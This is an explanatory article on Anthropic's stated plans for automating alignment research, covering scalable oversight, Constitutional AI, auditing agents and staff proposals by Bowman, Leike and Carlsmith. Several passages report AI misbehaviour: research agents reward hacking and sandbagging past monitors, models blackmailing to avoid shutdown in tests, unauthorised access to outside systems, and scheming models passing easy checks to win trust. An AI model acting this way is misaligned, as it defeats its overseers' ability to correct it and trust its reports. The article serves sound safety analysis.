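# Anthropic's stated plans for automating alignment research

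## What automating alignment research means at Anthropic

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on finding out whether they do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has held since 2023 that AI systems will have to do part of this work. Automating alignment research means having AI systems, at Anthropic mostly Claude, take over some or all of its steps from people.

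One reason Anthropic gives for automating alignment research is that human supervision has limits. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares people supervising a system more capable than themselves to a chess novice, who can hardly detect a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily detects a novice's. Methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided are called scalable oversight, and Anthropic expected that AI systems would have to supply some of that supervision. The other reason is pace. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that the most capable models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks whether they could speed up alignment research to a similar degree.

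Anthropic releases Claude in several sizes. Sonnet is the mid-sized line, Opus is a larger one, and the number after the name marks the generation. Mythos appeared in 2026, and the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* relays leaked information that places it in a new tier above Opus.

### The parts of the work

In 2023, Anthropic divided alignment research into "alignment capabilities", which covered new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which covered the study of whether those methods work and whether a model is really aligned. The company compared the two to the blue team and red team in a security exercise, where one side builds defences and the other looks for weaknesses. On Anthropic's website, its Alignment team divides its work in a similar way, with alignment training in one category and evaluation and oversight in the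 other. In practice, the work is made up of smaller activities, some of which are much easier to automate than others.

The first step is to propose a training method. For instance, a researcher might suspect that a certain mix of example conversations will make a model more honest. When an AI system takes over this step, it supplies the idea as well as the labour. Anthropic uses the term "automated alignment researcher" (AAR) for a Claude agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments.

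Running the experiment means writing the code, preparing the data, training a model and measuring the outcome. Much of this is ordinary engineering, and Anthropic makes its strongest claims for Claude at this stage. It reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that is already well specified. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, though the essay includes supporting test results.

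Auditing means searching a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. A human auditor talks to the model at length, varies the situation and looks for behaviour the developers did not intend. An auditing agent is an AI agent that does the same. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model test another through simulated multi-turn conversations. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

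Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. In 2023, Anthropic hoped it might one day allow something like a code review of a neural network. Automation here means having an AI system read a model's internals and describe them in words. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers at the company tried a version of this in December 2025 by training language models to answer plain-language questions about their own activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes text.

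The remaining task is to judge whether an experiment was sound and whether its outcome means what it appears to mean. An AI judge can do this too, as in Petri. But while a poor proposal leads to a failed experiment, a poor judgment can let a faulty training method into use or let a model with a hidden goal pass. Anthropic's April 2026 account of the AARs suggested that evaluation might become the main bottleneck in alignment research once agents could generate ideas and run experiments cheaply.

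### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether a machine can be left alone with a task depends heavily on how people would check that it had succeeded. A commuter who wants the fastest route to work can time four routes and have her answer within a week. Nobody needs to trust her judgment, because the times can be compared directly. Choosing a school for a child is harder to check, because the results take years to appear and sensible parents disagree about what counts as a good school. Exam averages are one measure, but a school can raise its average by turning weaker pupils away.

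Anthropic calls a task crisp if it has an objective score and fuzzy if assessing it takes judgment. On a crisp task, an agent can try hundreds of variations and discard the failures without human supervision. For its April 2026 experiment, the company deliberately chose an alignment problem with a single objective measure, and it acknowledged that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. For example, there is no agreed score for whether a model's apology for an error is honest, or whether a safety test resembles real use closely enough.

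Even on a crisp task, an AI can raise the measured score without doing the intended task, like the school that turns pupils away. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Some of the AARs did it in the April experiment, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

In the same account, Anthropic said that alignment research involves fuzzy problems more often than capabilities research does, meaning the work of making models better at tasks in general. If that is right, automation will tend to help capabilities research sooner, since agents make the fastest progress where a score guides them. A company's models could then improve faster than its means of checking them, even if it applied the same agents to both kinds of research.

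### Three degrees of automation

"Automated research" can describe anything from a program that completes a line of code to a system that runs a laboratory. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's progress to an employee's career is a useful way to divide this range. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified. More experienced employees are given a goal and work out the approach themselves, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. These levels correspond to three possible arrangements for automating alignment research.

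- **AI as a tool.** A researcher decides on each step and asks the system for a piece of it, such as a function, a summary or a batch of test questions. The researcher checks what comes back. Anthropic places its staff's use of early chatbots, from which they copied short pieces of code into their own editors, in 2023 to 2025.
- **AI running experiments towards a goal that people set.** People choose the problem and the measure of success. The agent picks the methods, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. The April 2026 experiment was of this type.
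- **AI choosing the problems and judging the answers.** The system decides what is worth studying, and also when a result is good enough to rely on. People may still supervise, but they no longer supply either the question or the verdict.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that people still had to supply the goals and that large gaps persisted in Claude's judgment about which ones to pursue. In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

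Anthropic also uses a finer scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a range from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the system does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This corresponds roughly to running experiments towards a set goal. Anthropic counts work as AL5 only if the system also identifies the problem and puts the solution into use. In September 2026, the company reported that none of the work it had measured was at that level.

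This scale covers all AI research and development, of which alignment research is a small part. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, is similarly broad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that systems might soon be capable of this (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Because so much automated AI research is engineering with a clear test of success, a high figure for it is weak evidence about automated alignment research.

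### Who speaks for Anthropic

No single document sets out Anthropic's plan for automating alignment research, so readers have to piece it together from sources that differ in how far they bind the company. In 2023, Anthropic described its research plans as short-term bets to which it had "little attachment".

Formal documents carry the most weight. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's policy on the risks of its models and the safeguards they require. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, called an earlier version a "set of voluntary commitments" in his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The policy thus binds Anthropic only as far as the company chooses, and the company has revised it repeatedly. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger its models pose. It also issues system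 cards with new models, which report on capabilities and safety tests. Since it began preparing to sell shares to the public, it has also made statements in a prospectus, and securities law gives investors a remedy if those statements are false.

These documents can seem to conflict when they address different questions. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the RSP's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the progress Anthropic expects.

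Essays by Anthropic's leaders are better evidence of how those leaders think than of what the company has committed to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, writes under his own name, and some of his essays contain commitments while others contain forecasts. *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro, appeared on the company's website with a note that the staff remarks it quotes are individual views and "not official company positions".

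It is harder to tell whether personal posts by staff speak for the company. When METR published its assessment, the co-founder Sam McCandlish responded from his own account on X. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he gave his personal view of the findings and announced that a company report would follow. Many technical proposals appear on the Alignment Science Blog, which its editors set up for research notes and early findings that they did not think warranted full publication. A proposal there may show what a researcher at Anthropic considers sensible without showing that the company has adopted it. A recruitment notice can be better evidence of what the company has adopted. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic lists "Automated Alignment Research" among the team's current topics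 and defines it as "building and aligning" a system that can speed up and improve such research. The word "aligning" is important because it makes the automated researcher one more system whose alignment somebody has to establish.

Another source is research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the company launched in December 2024 to support safety research and develop new researchers. The fellows work with open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, so they usually don't study Claude's internals. Their results are evidence about what a method can do, but they don't commit Anthropic to anything. A method that succeeds on a small public model may also fail on a large commercial one.

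Nearly all figures about Claude's role inside Anthropic come from Anthropic. METR's assessment is a partial exception. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

### Documents and experiments, March 2023 to November 2026

Entries with only a month for technical work follow the index of the Alignment Science Blog.

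- **8 March 2023:** *Core views on AI safety*, on the company's research strategy.
- **December 2024:** launch of the Anthropic Fellows Program.
- **March 2025:** *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a trial of audits on a model with a deliberately implanted goal.
- **March 2025:** *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, on AI systems that secretly underperform in research.
- **April 2025:** *Putting up Bumpers*, a proposal for catching and fixing misalignment without first solving alignment.
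- **July 2025:** *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.
- **October 2025:** Petri, the open-source auditing tool.
- **October 2025:** a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.
- **December 2025:** Bloom, an open-source tool that generates tests of a chosen behaviour.
- **January 2026:** *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.
- **March 2026:** AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours for testing audit methods.
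- **March 2026:** A3, an agent that corrects safety failures with little human intervention.
- **14 April 2026:** *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the experiment on weak-to-strong supervision.
- **4 June 2026:** *When AI builds itself*, on the automation of AI development at Anthropic.
- **June 2026:** *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, on threats such as deliberate underperformance in alignment research.
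- **July 2026:** a revised RSP, with a threshold for AI-driven acceleration that Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.
- **August 2026:** a Risk Report in which, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached that threshold.
- **August 2026:** the experiment on ten alignment failures.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei's essay calling on the industry to slow down.
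- **17 September 2026:** the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic's measure of how much of its AI research Claude does.
- **Early November 2026:** a prospectus amendment with the warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold.
- **5 November 2026:** METR's outside assessment.
- **9 November 2026:** the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card.
- **10 November 2026:** a second prospectus amendment, with the determination that Anthropic has met the threshold.

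Two further reports from 2026 cover unintended actions by Claude models. One describes four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

### Timing and trust

Each of these cases raises the questions of when AI could take over alignment work and what would justify trusting it with that work. The answer to the first may be a date, a level of capability, or a claim that the handover has already begun. The justification for trust may be a record of sound results, audits of the model, evidence from its internals, or people inspecting what it did.

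A system can be ready in the first sense but not the second. Researchers at Anthropic reported in March 2025 that current models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in machine-learning experiments and research decisions, and that simple AI monitors failed to detect it. A model that can do this is by definition competent enough for the work. A well-protected score would expose much of the shortfall on a crisp task, but on a fuzzy task the supervisor may have nothing to compare the result with. After its April 2026 experiment, Anthropic concluded that any use of automated researchers would require evaluations that the agents cannot tamper with and human inspection of their results and methods.

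## The 2023 Core Views and AI that supervises AI

*Core views on AI safety*, dated 8 March 2023, makes Anthropic's general case for having AI do safety work, and the case is mostly about supervision. Training a language model to behave well takes a great deal of feedback on its answers, and Anthropic doubted that people could keep supplying it. They might know too little to judge an answer, or the model might fool them into rewarding misleading advice. They might also judge well given enough time, but not be able to do so for as many answers as training requires.

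Anthropic believed that "the only way to provide the necessary supervision" would be for AI systems to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. The company wanted AI systems to apply a small amount of careful human judgment on a much larger scale. Similarly, a chief examiner can extend her judgment to thousands of exam scripts by writing a marking guide, provided that the guide is good and her assistants apply it faithfully.

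Anthropic was hopeful because language models learn a lot about human values from their initial training text, and it expected larger models to understand those values more accurately. But understanding someone's values doesn't guarantee acting in accordance with them. A salesman, for example, can use his knowledge of what a customer values to sell him the wrong car. Anthropic wanted models to both understand human values and act in accordance with them, but what models learn from text mainly helps with understanding.

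The word "only" is questionable, since Anthropic described another approach in the same document. In process-oriented learning, people reward a system for following steps that they understand, whether or not it reaches the desired result. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities". But it expected some of the feedback to come from "humans or their proxies", and those proxies could include AI supervisors.

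Anthropic wrote much less about AI doing research. It said that better alignment training lets AI systems assist with alignment research by making them more honest and more corrigible (willing to accept correction). On this view, each generation of methods produces the assistants that help develop the next. The plan is vulnerable to a model that has learned only to appear honest, because researchers would rely on it to find faults like its own.

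### Constitutional AI

Anthropic already had a working example of AI supervision. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without having people label which ones were harmful.

The usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands of them, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the main model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces the human choices about harm with those of an AI system that applies a short list of written principles. The list was a forerunner of the far longer constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026.

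The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. The researchers then instruct the model to say what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they instruct it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers ran this cycle of critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles. They then trained a fresh model on the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

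In the next stage, this model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave a separate feedback model the conversation, both answers and one principle, and had it choose the better answer in a multiple-choice format. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each option, scaled so that the two added up to one. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, became 0.75 and 0.25. They then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

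Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models and compared their answers found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human feedback. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the model's objections over evasive ones. The older human comparisons used to train the human-feedback models had tended to reward evasive answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the new instruction probably lowered the score of the human-feedback model trained to be both helpful and harmless. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that AI judgments were better than human judgments made under the same instructions.

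The critiques were also less reliable than the revisions. In another example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and by the fourth round the model criticizes its own answer as possibly too intense for young children, although no child is in the conversation. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well without them. They kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a critique that makes little difference to the revision is weak evidence of why the revision improved.

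With too much training, some models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. This was a mild case of reward hacking, and the researchers responded by rewriting some of the principles.

People still did much of the work in Constitutional AI. They chose the principles, in what Bai and colleagues called a fairly ad hoc way, and supplied all the judgments about helpfulness. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model generated the other 140,335 from examples. People also judged the finished models. The AI systems produced training data for an experiment that people had designed, so the method automated part of supervision but very little research.

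The method was also tested on questions where people could check the outcome. A crowdworker, for example, can tell that advice on stealing groceries is harmful. The method's success is good evidence that AI can take over judgments that people could make themselves, but much weaker evidence about the case that worried Anthropic in 2023, in which they can't. Bai and colleagues also warned that, with less need for human feedback, developers might release systems that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

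### What AI help could do in three scenarios

Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three broad scenarios. It did not work out what AI help could achieve in each, but readers can infer a good deal about this from the descriptions.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient for alignment. AI systems could take over much of the routine alignment work, because an AI supervisor trained with these methods would probably be trustworthy too. This would mostly make the work faster and cheaper, since catastrophic safety failures would be unlikely anyway. The main remaining dangers would be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Better-aligned models would not solve these problems, which Anthropic expected to require research by universities and civil society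 as well as AI companies.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Extra research labour would be worth most here. In what Anthropic called "medium-easy" cases, developers can make steady progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI, and AI agents could run many of the trials. In "medium-hard" cases, interpretability looks like the best hope, because good behaviour no longer shows that a model is safe. AI systems could help study a model's internals, and Anthropic later built agents that audit models, but people would need a way to check the agents' reports. Evan Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems before it can help with them.

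In the pessimistic scenario, no research by people or machines will make it possible to control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic said its role would then be to present evidence of failure and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. AI systems could help collect that evidence, but they could not establish that a more capable model was safe, since the supervisor might share the fault it was supposed to detect. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress while concentrating on safety research. Researchers could then get help only from existing systems.

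### Recognising a pessimistic world

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. A long run of good results from AI supervisors would be consistent with both. The company therefore said it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

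Anthropic also posted a summary of the document on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. One reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, and how it was preparing for the near-pessimistic one. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, declined to give an official probability but said that views inside the company averaged out to a nearly even spread. He knew of no real empirical evidence that favoured one scenario over another. In most pessimistic scenarios, he said, the first goal was to recognise the situation. Models might try to deceive people before they were good at it, so one idea was to look for early attempts in small models. Olah also said that Anthropic's research was then in some ways more invested in the optimistic scenarios, partly because progress there was easier.

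Another commenter found this unsatisfactory, writing that Anthropic had said little about how sounding the alarm would work and had made no binding commitments about it. The commenter added that an even spread of probabilities let the company defend building larger models against any objection by appealing to whichever scenario suited the argument. *Anthropic and Dario's dream*, a later LessWrong essay, also objects that Anthropic did not explain how it would put a call for a pause into practice.

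Anthropic proposed using interpretability to recognise a pessimistic world, although some critics say it never explained how it would do so. It expected that, if its supervision methods worked, they would produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Such results could mean that Anthropic was in a very optimistic world or in one of the most pessimistic. Anthropic wrote that telling these apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

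Anthropic named a method and called it a "big, risky bet". It did not say which findings would count as proof of a pessimistic world or who would make that judgment. It promised to commit, in the near future, to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. The first version of the RSP followed later that year.

As of late 2025, Hubinger wrote, researchers had little evidence to rule out the hard cases, because people could still understand what current models were doing by reading the record. His colleague Jan Leike made a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, describing alignment work as still "on easy mode" while models were not really superhuman. If they are right, Constitutional AI and its successors had not yet been tested on the problem that Anthropic proposed AI supervision to solve.

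### Timing without a handover date

In 2023 Anthropic estimated the probability of human-level AI, but not of automated alignment research. It reasoned from the computation used in training, which it estimated had grown about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models, and another 50-fold between GPT-3 and the best models of 2023. It expected roughly a further 1,000-fold increase over the next five years. If capability kept rising with computation, it would improve significantly more than it had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and many of Anthropic's staff felt that this could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

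Anthropic concluded that there was a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade (by 2033), though it admitted that the last step of its reasoning relied on intuition. The calculation left out improvements in algorithms, which would tend to make such AI arrive sooner.

Anthropic thought that feedback loops, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, could make the change especially fast. It saw early signs of this in code models that made researchers more productive and in Constitutional AI, a safety technique that reduced the need for human feedback. It acknowledged that safety research in general could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it must make every effort to prevent this. *Anthropic and Dario's dream* goes further and questions whether using AI to solve alignment would differ in practice from recursive self-improvement.

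Anthropic set no date for handing alignment work to AI systems, which fits its view of its plans as short-term bets. It also set no test that a system would have to pass first. This is the more serious gap, because setting a test does not require predicting when capable systems will arrive. Bai and colleagues came closest to a test when they wrote that AI supervision might remain possible for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities kept pace with those of the system it supervised, and if the supervisor stayed aligned. They did not say how to measure the supervisor's alignment.

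## Staff proposals for handing alignment work to AI

Anthropic left the questions of timing and trust open in 2023, and the fullest answers since then have come from individual researchers. Sam Bowman, Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger published theirs while working at Anthropic, and Joe Carlsmith gave his as a visiting speaker before joining the staff. All four express personal views. Bowman warned that he was making no firm commitments on Anthropic's behalf and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of his major points. Hubinger adapted his text for the public from a document he wrote for colleagues.

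### Bowman's three chapters

Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* on 3 September 2024. It lists what he thinks Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, must accomplish for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. He divides the work into three chapters by how capable the best models are, with transformative AI (TAI) as the dividing line. He roughly defines TAI as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He assumes that if TAI is possible, it will probably arrive this decade, and that substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years. He considers these assumptions plausible enough to plan around, but not certain.

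Chapter 1 is preparation, and Bowman placed the world of 2024 in it. By the time models can automate large parts of research, developers need to know how to get useful work out of them safely. He doesn't require perfect alignment at this point. The systems would not yet be making the highest-stakes decisions, and people would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But he does want a good deal in place first:

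- Training methods that produce trustworthy agents for complex, open-ended tasks. Bowman considers scalable oversight the central part of this work.
- Safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. Researchers would test them by building misaligned toy systems that try to get past them.
- Safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe under stated conditions. They would draw on interpretability, on tests of rare but important inputs, and on new basic science.
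- Evidence that the company's risk tests still work once models can recognise a test.
- Security that keeps all but the most sophisticated state attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that define it.
- An internal team that challenges the safety claims, a board that rules on them, and ideally outside organisations that the public trusts to judge them.
- Preparations for a pause of unknown length, in case making TAI safe proves extremely difficult.

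Bowman also wants Anthropic to stay close to the frontier of capability, because its safety research depends on access to the strongest models. He calls this perhaps the top priority of the chapter, as long as it stays within the limits set by safety.

In Chapter 2, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models start to qualify as transformative AI, but people can still loosely follow how they succeed in most cases. AI speeds up both capabilities and safety research. Bowman's main goal for safety research is a method for aligning substantially superhuman systems. By the end of this period, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" either the core challenges of alignment or a related goal, such as corrigibility, that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. If the preparation went well, human-level automated researchers could do much of the work, but people would need to understand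 enough of it to be confident in their own assessment of progress.

He attaches further conditions to this stage:

- Security that can withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states, even if it severely restricts how human researchers work.
- A risk assessment of every significant advance, fast and largely automatic, since progress would be too quick for occasional tests.
- Protection against models that recognise an evaluation and influence its result without writing down their reasoning.
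- Wide release only when the developer has good reason to be very confident in its safeguards, and otherwise release to vetted partners or under especially close monitoring.
- Serious attention to the welfare of the AI systems themselves, provided that it does not undermine the main safety goals.

Chapter 3 begins when the best models are broadly superhuman, and it has no checklist. Bowman argues that events would by then be moving too fast for developers to recover from a major error, so they must already have solved the main safety problems. Automated systems would do any remaining research better than people could. That depends on success in Chapter 2, because a more capable system is of little use to a developer who cannot trust its findings. Bowman wants institutions with democratic legitimacy to take over the large decisions at this stage.

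The plan thus relies on imperfectly aligned AI systems to produce a near-perfect solution. This is possible, just as a careless mathematician can write a correct proof and a careful reader can confirm it. But Bowman does not explain how people would confirm that they had solved alignment perfectly, and he warns that Chapter 2 could end abruptly if AI research accelerates enough.

### Leike's "minimal viable product"

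The idea of delegating alignment research to AI is older than Bowman's essay. Leike argued for it on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022, when he worked on OpenAI's alignment team. He thought people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves. They could aim instead for a "minimal viable product", meaning an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

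Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. People could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. It could be useful without access to the open internet and without revealing everything it knew. Leike therefore expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose system.

The proposal assumes that recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. Leike argued that if people couldn't recognise a good alignment proposal, even with AI help, they would also fail to adopt good proposals from other people. But AI proposals may be harder to judge, because someone who picks the most convincing of a million proposals is also selecting for mistakes that look convincing, and human colleagues don't produce that many.

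Leike acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment research. He thought machine-learning research would probably become automated anyway, in which case his plan would not change the overall pace.

OpenAI made a version of this its official goal in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023), an interview with Leike, summarised the plan as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI intended to automate the search for problematic behaviour and internals in models. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its techniques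 could detect the worst of them.

In May 2024, about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*.

### Leike's view in 2026

In January 2026, Leike published *Alignment is not solved: But it increasingly looks solvable*. He recalled being nervous enough about alignment in early 2025 to write an internal memo. Developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or deceived people. In test scenarios, most would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

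Over the following months, scores from automated audits improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the Claude models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Some additional training data and prompts reduced behaviour such as blackmail to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He also considered whether the models behaved well only because they recognised the tests. His colleagues found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise them, and the finished model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. He concluded that test awareness played a fairly minor part in the improvement.

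Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagrees with the general picture. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seemed much more misaligned in use than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He also found that models barely seemed to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. His account is one user's experience rather than a measurement, but it concerns the kind of work that audits of blackmail and deception don't cover.

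Leike reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that reasoning did not help much on the fuzzy tasks for which researchers had reliable answers, so the oversight techniques had little to improve.

Leike argued that automation could go ahead anyway, because researchers had found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. In weak-to-strong supervision, where a stronger model learns from a weaker model's judgments, they can measure how far training closes the gap between the weaker model's score and the stronger model's best attainable score. They can also audit commercial models to measure their behaviour, and use automated attacks to measure the strength of safeguards. For other areas, Leike suggested writing a marking scheme and refining it until it became hard to cheat.

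By Leike's account, Claude was already writing almost all of the alignment team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts. Since Sonnet 3.7, it had also been passing the team's interview on generating research ideas. In an informal poll in late 2025, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. All of this evidence comes from inside Anthropic, and most of it concerns engineering and reading. Leike argued that even this much automation would be valuable, because decisions that depend on research taste took up only a small fraction of his colleagues' time. But those decisions can still have a large effect on the results.

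He also raised the standard of trust, from a system "sufficiently aligned" to help in 2022 to a model in 2026 that was as good as his team at alignment research and that they would trust more than themselves to do it well. He believed the team could meet this standard because they would be able to read and understand what a human-level researcher was doing.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave his talk at Anthropic in April 2025, when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The talk therefore shows what Anthropic researchers were discussing with an outside specialist, and it was not a staff proposal at the time. Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had left Open Philanthropy at the end of October and would join Anthropic in mid-November. He now works on Claude's constitution, according to Forethought's *Joe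 Carlsmith*.

He described AI safety with a deliberately simple model of one developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built, and the safety range is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The developer succeeds if the frontier stays within the safety range all the way to superintelligence.

Two feedback loops act on these quantities. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which pushes the frontier outwards faster. In the safety loop, more capable systems help with alignment research, risk evaluation, coordination and governance. This can widen the safety range and also slow the frontier, for example if a developer sees better evidence of danger and decides to wait. If AI labour went only into capabilities, a small number of slow human researchers would have to keep up with it. Carlsmith therefore thought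 automating alignment research was probably crucial, unless alignment turned out to be easy or the world paused AI development for a long time.

He adopted Leike's milestone and defined it as safely automating research at the level of top human experts. People could still check the work once the milestone was reached, just as a laboratory can review an excellent scientist's experiments.

Carlsmith considered evaluation a more basic obstacle than a shortage of training data or effort. Some empirical tasks can be scored, and researchers can test the predictions of most other empirical work. Conceptual research, such as an argument that an entire safety strategy is sound, may offer neither a score nor a testable prediction, and people have a poor record of settling such questions by argument.

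He proposed automating empirical alignment research first and using it to make conceptual research easier to evaluate. Automated researchers could, for instance, insert deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and measure which oversight methods detect them. They could also train a model on problems that people can check and study how it performs on harder ones. But evidence of this kind is reliable only if the model is not scheming, or deliberately misleading the people who test it. A scheming model could pass the easier problems to be trusted with the harder ones.

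### The case in three premises

These proposals differ in detail, but they share an argument:

1. AI systems become useful alignment researchers before they become too dangerous to use.
2. People can check the systems' research well enough to rely on it.
3. The gains arrive in time to align the more capable systems that come next.

If all three premises are true, developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safe.

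Current models are clearly useful for well-defined research tasks, but their ability to do open-ended research is less certain. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports on a study co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in which AI agents failed to do open-ended research on their own. The agents abandoned promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback. The study is modest evidence because it assessed only two agent-written papers and some of its design choices were subjective.

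The abilities needed for more ambitious research could also make a system more dangerous. Hubinger worries most about training on tasks that require a model to influence the world over long periods, such as running a business. Such tasks reward acquiring resources and power, and could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent might then pretend to be aligned so that training would not change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had yet to do much training of this kind. An assistant that runs short experiments may never need such training, but a system that directs a research programme for months might.

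#### Can people check the research?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people may miss serious errors even if the automated researchers are not scheming. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and thank Leike and Hubinger for reviewing or discussing the paper.

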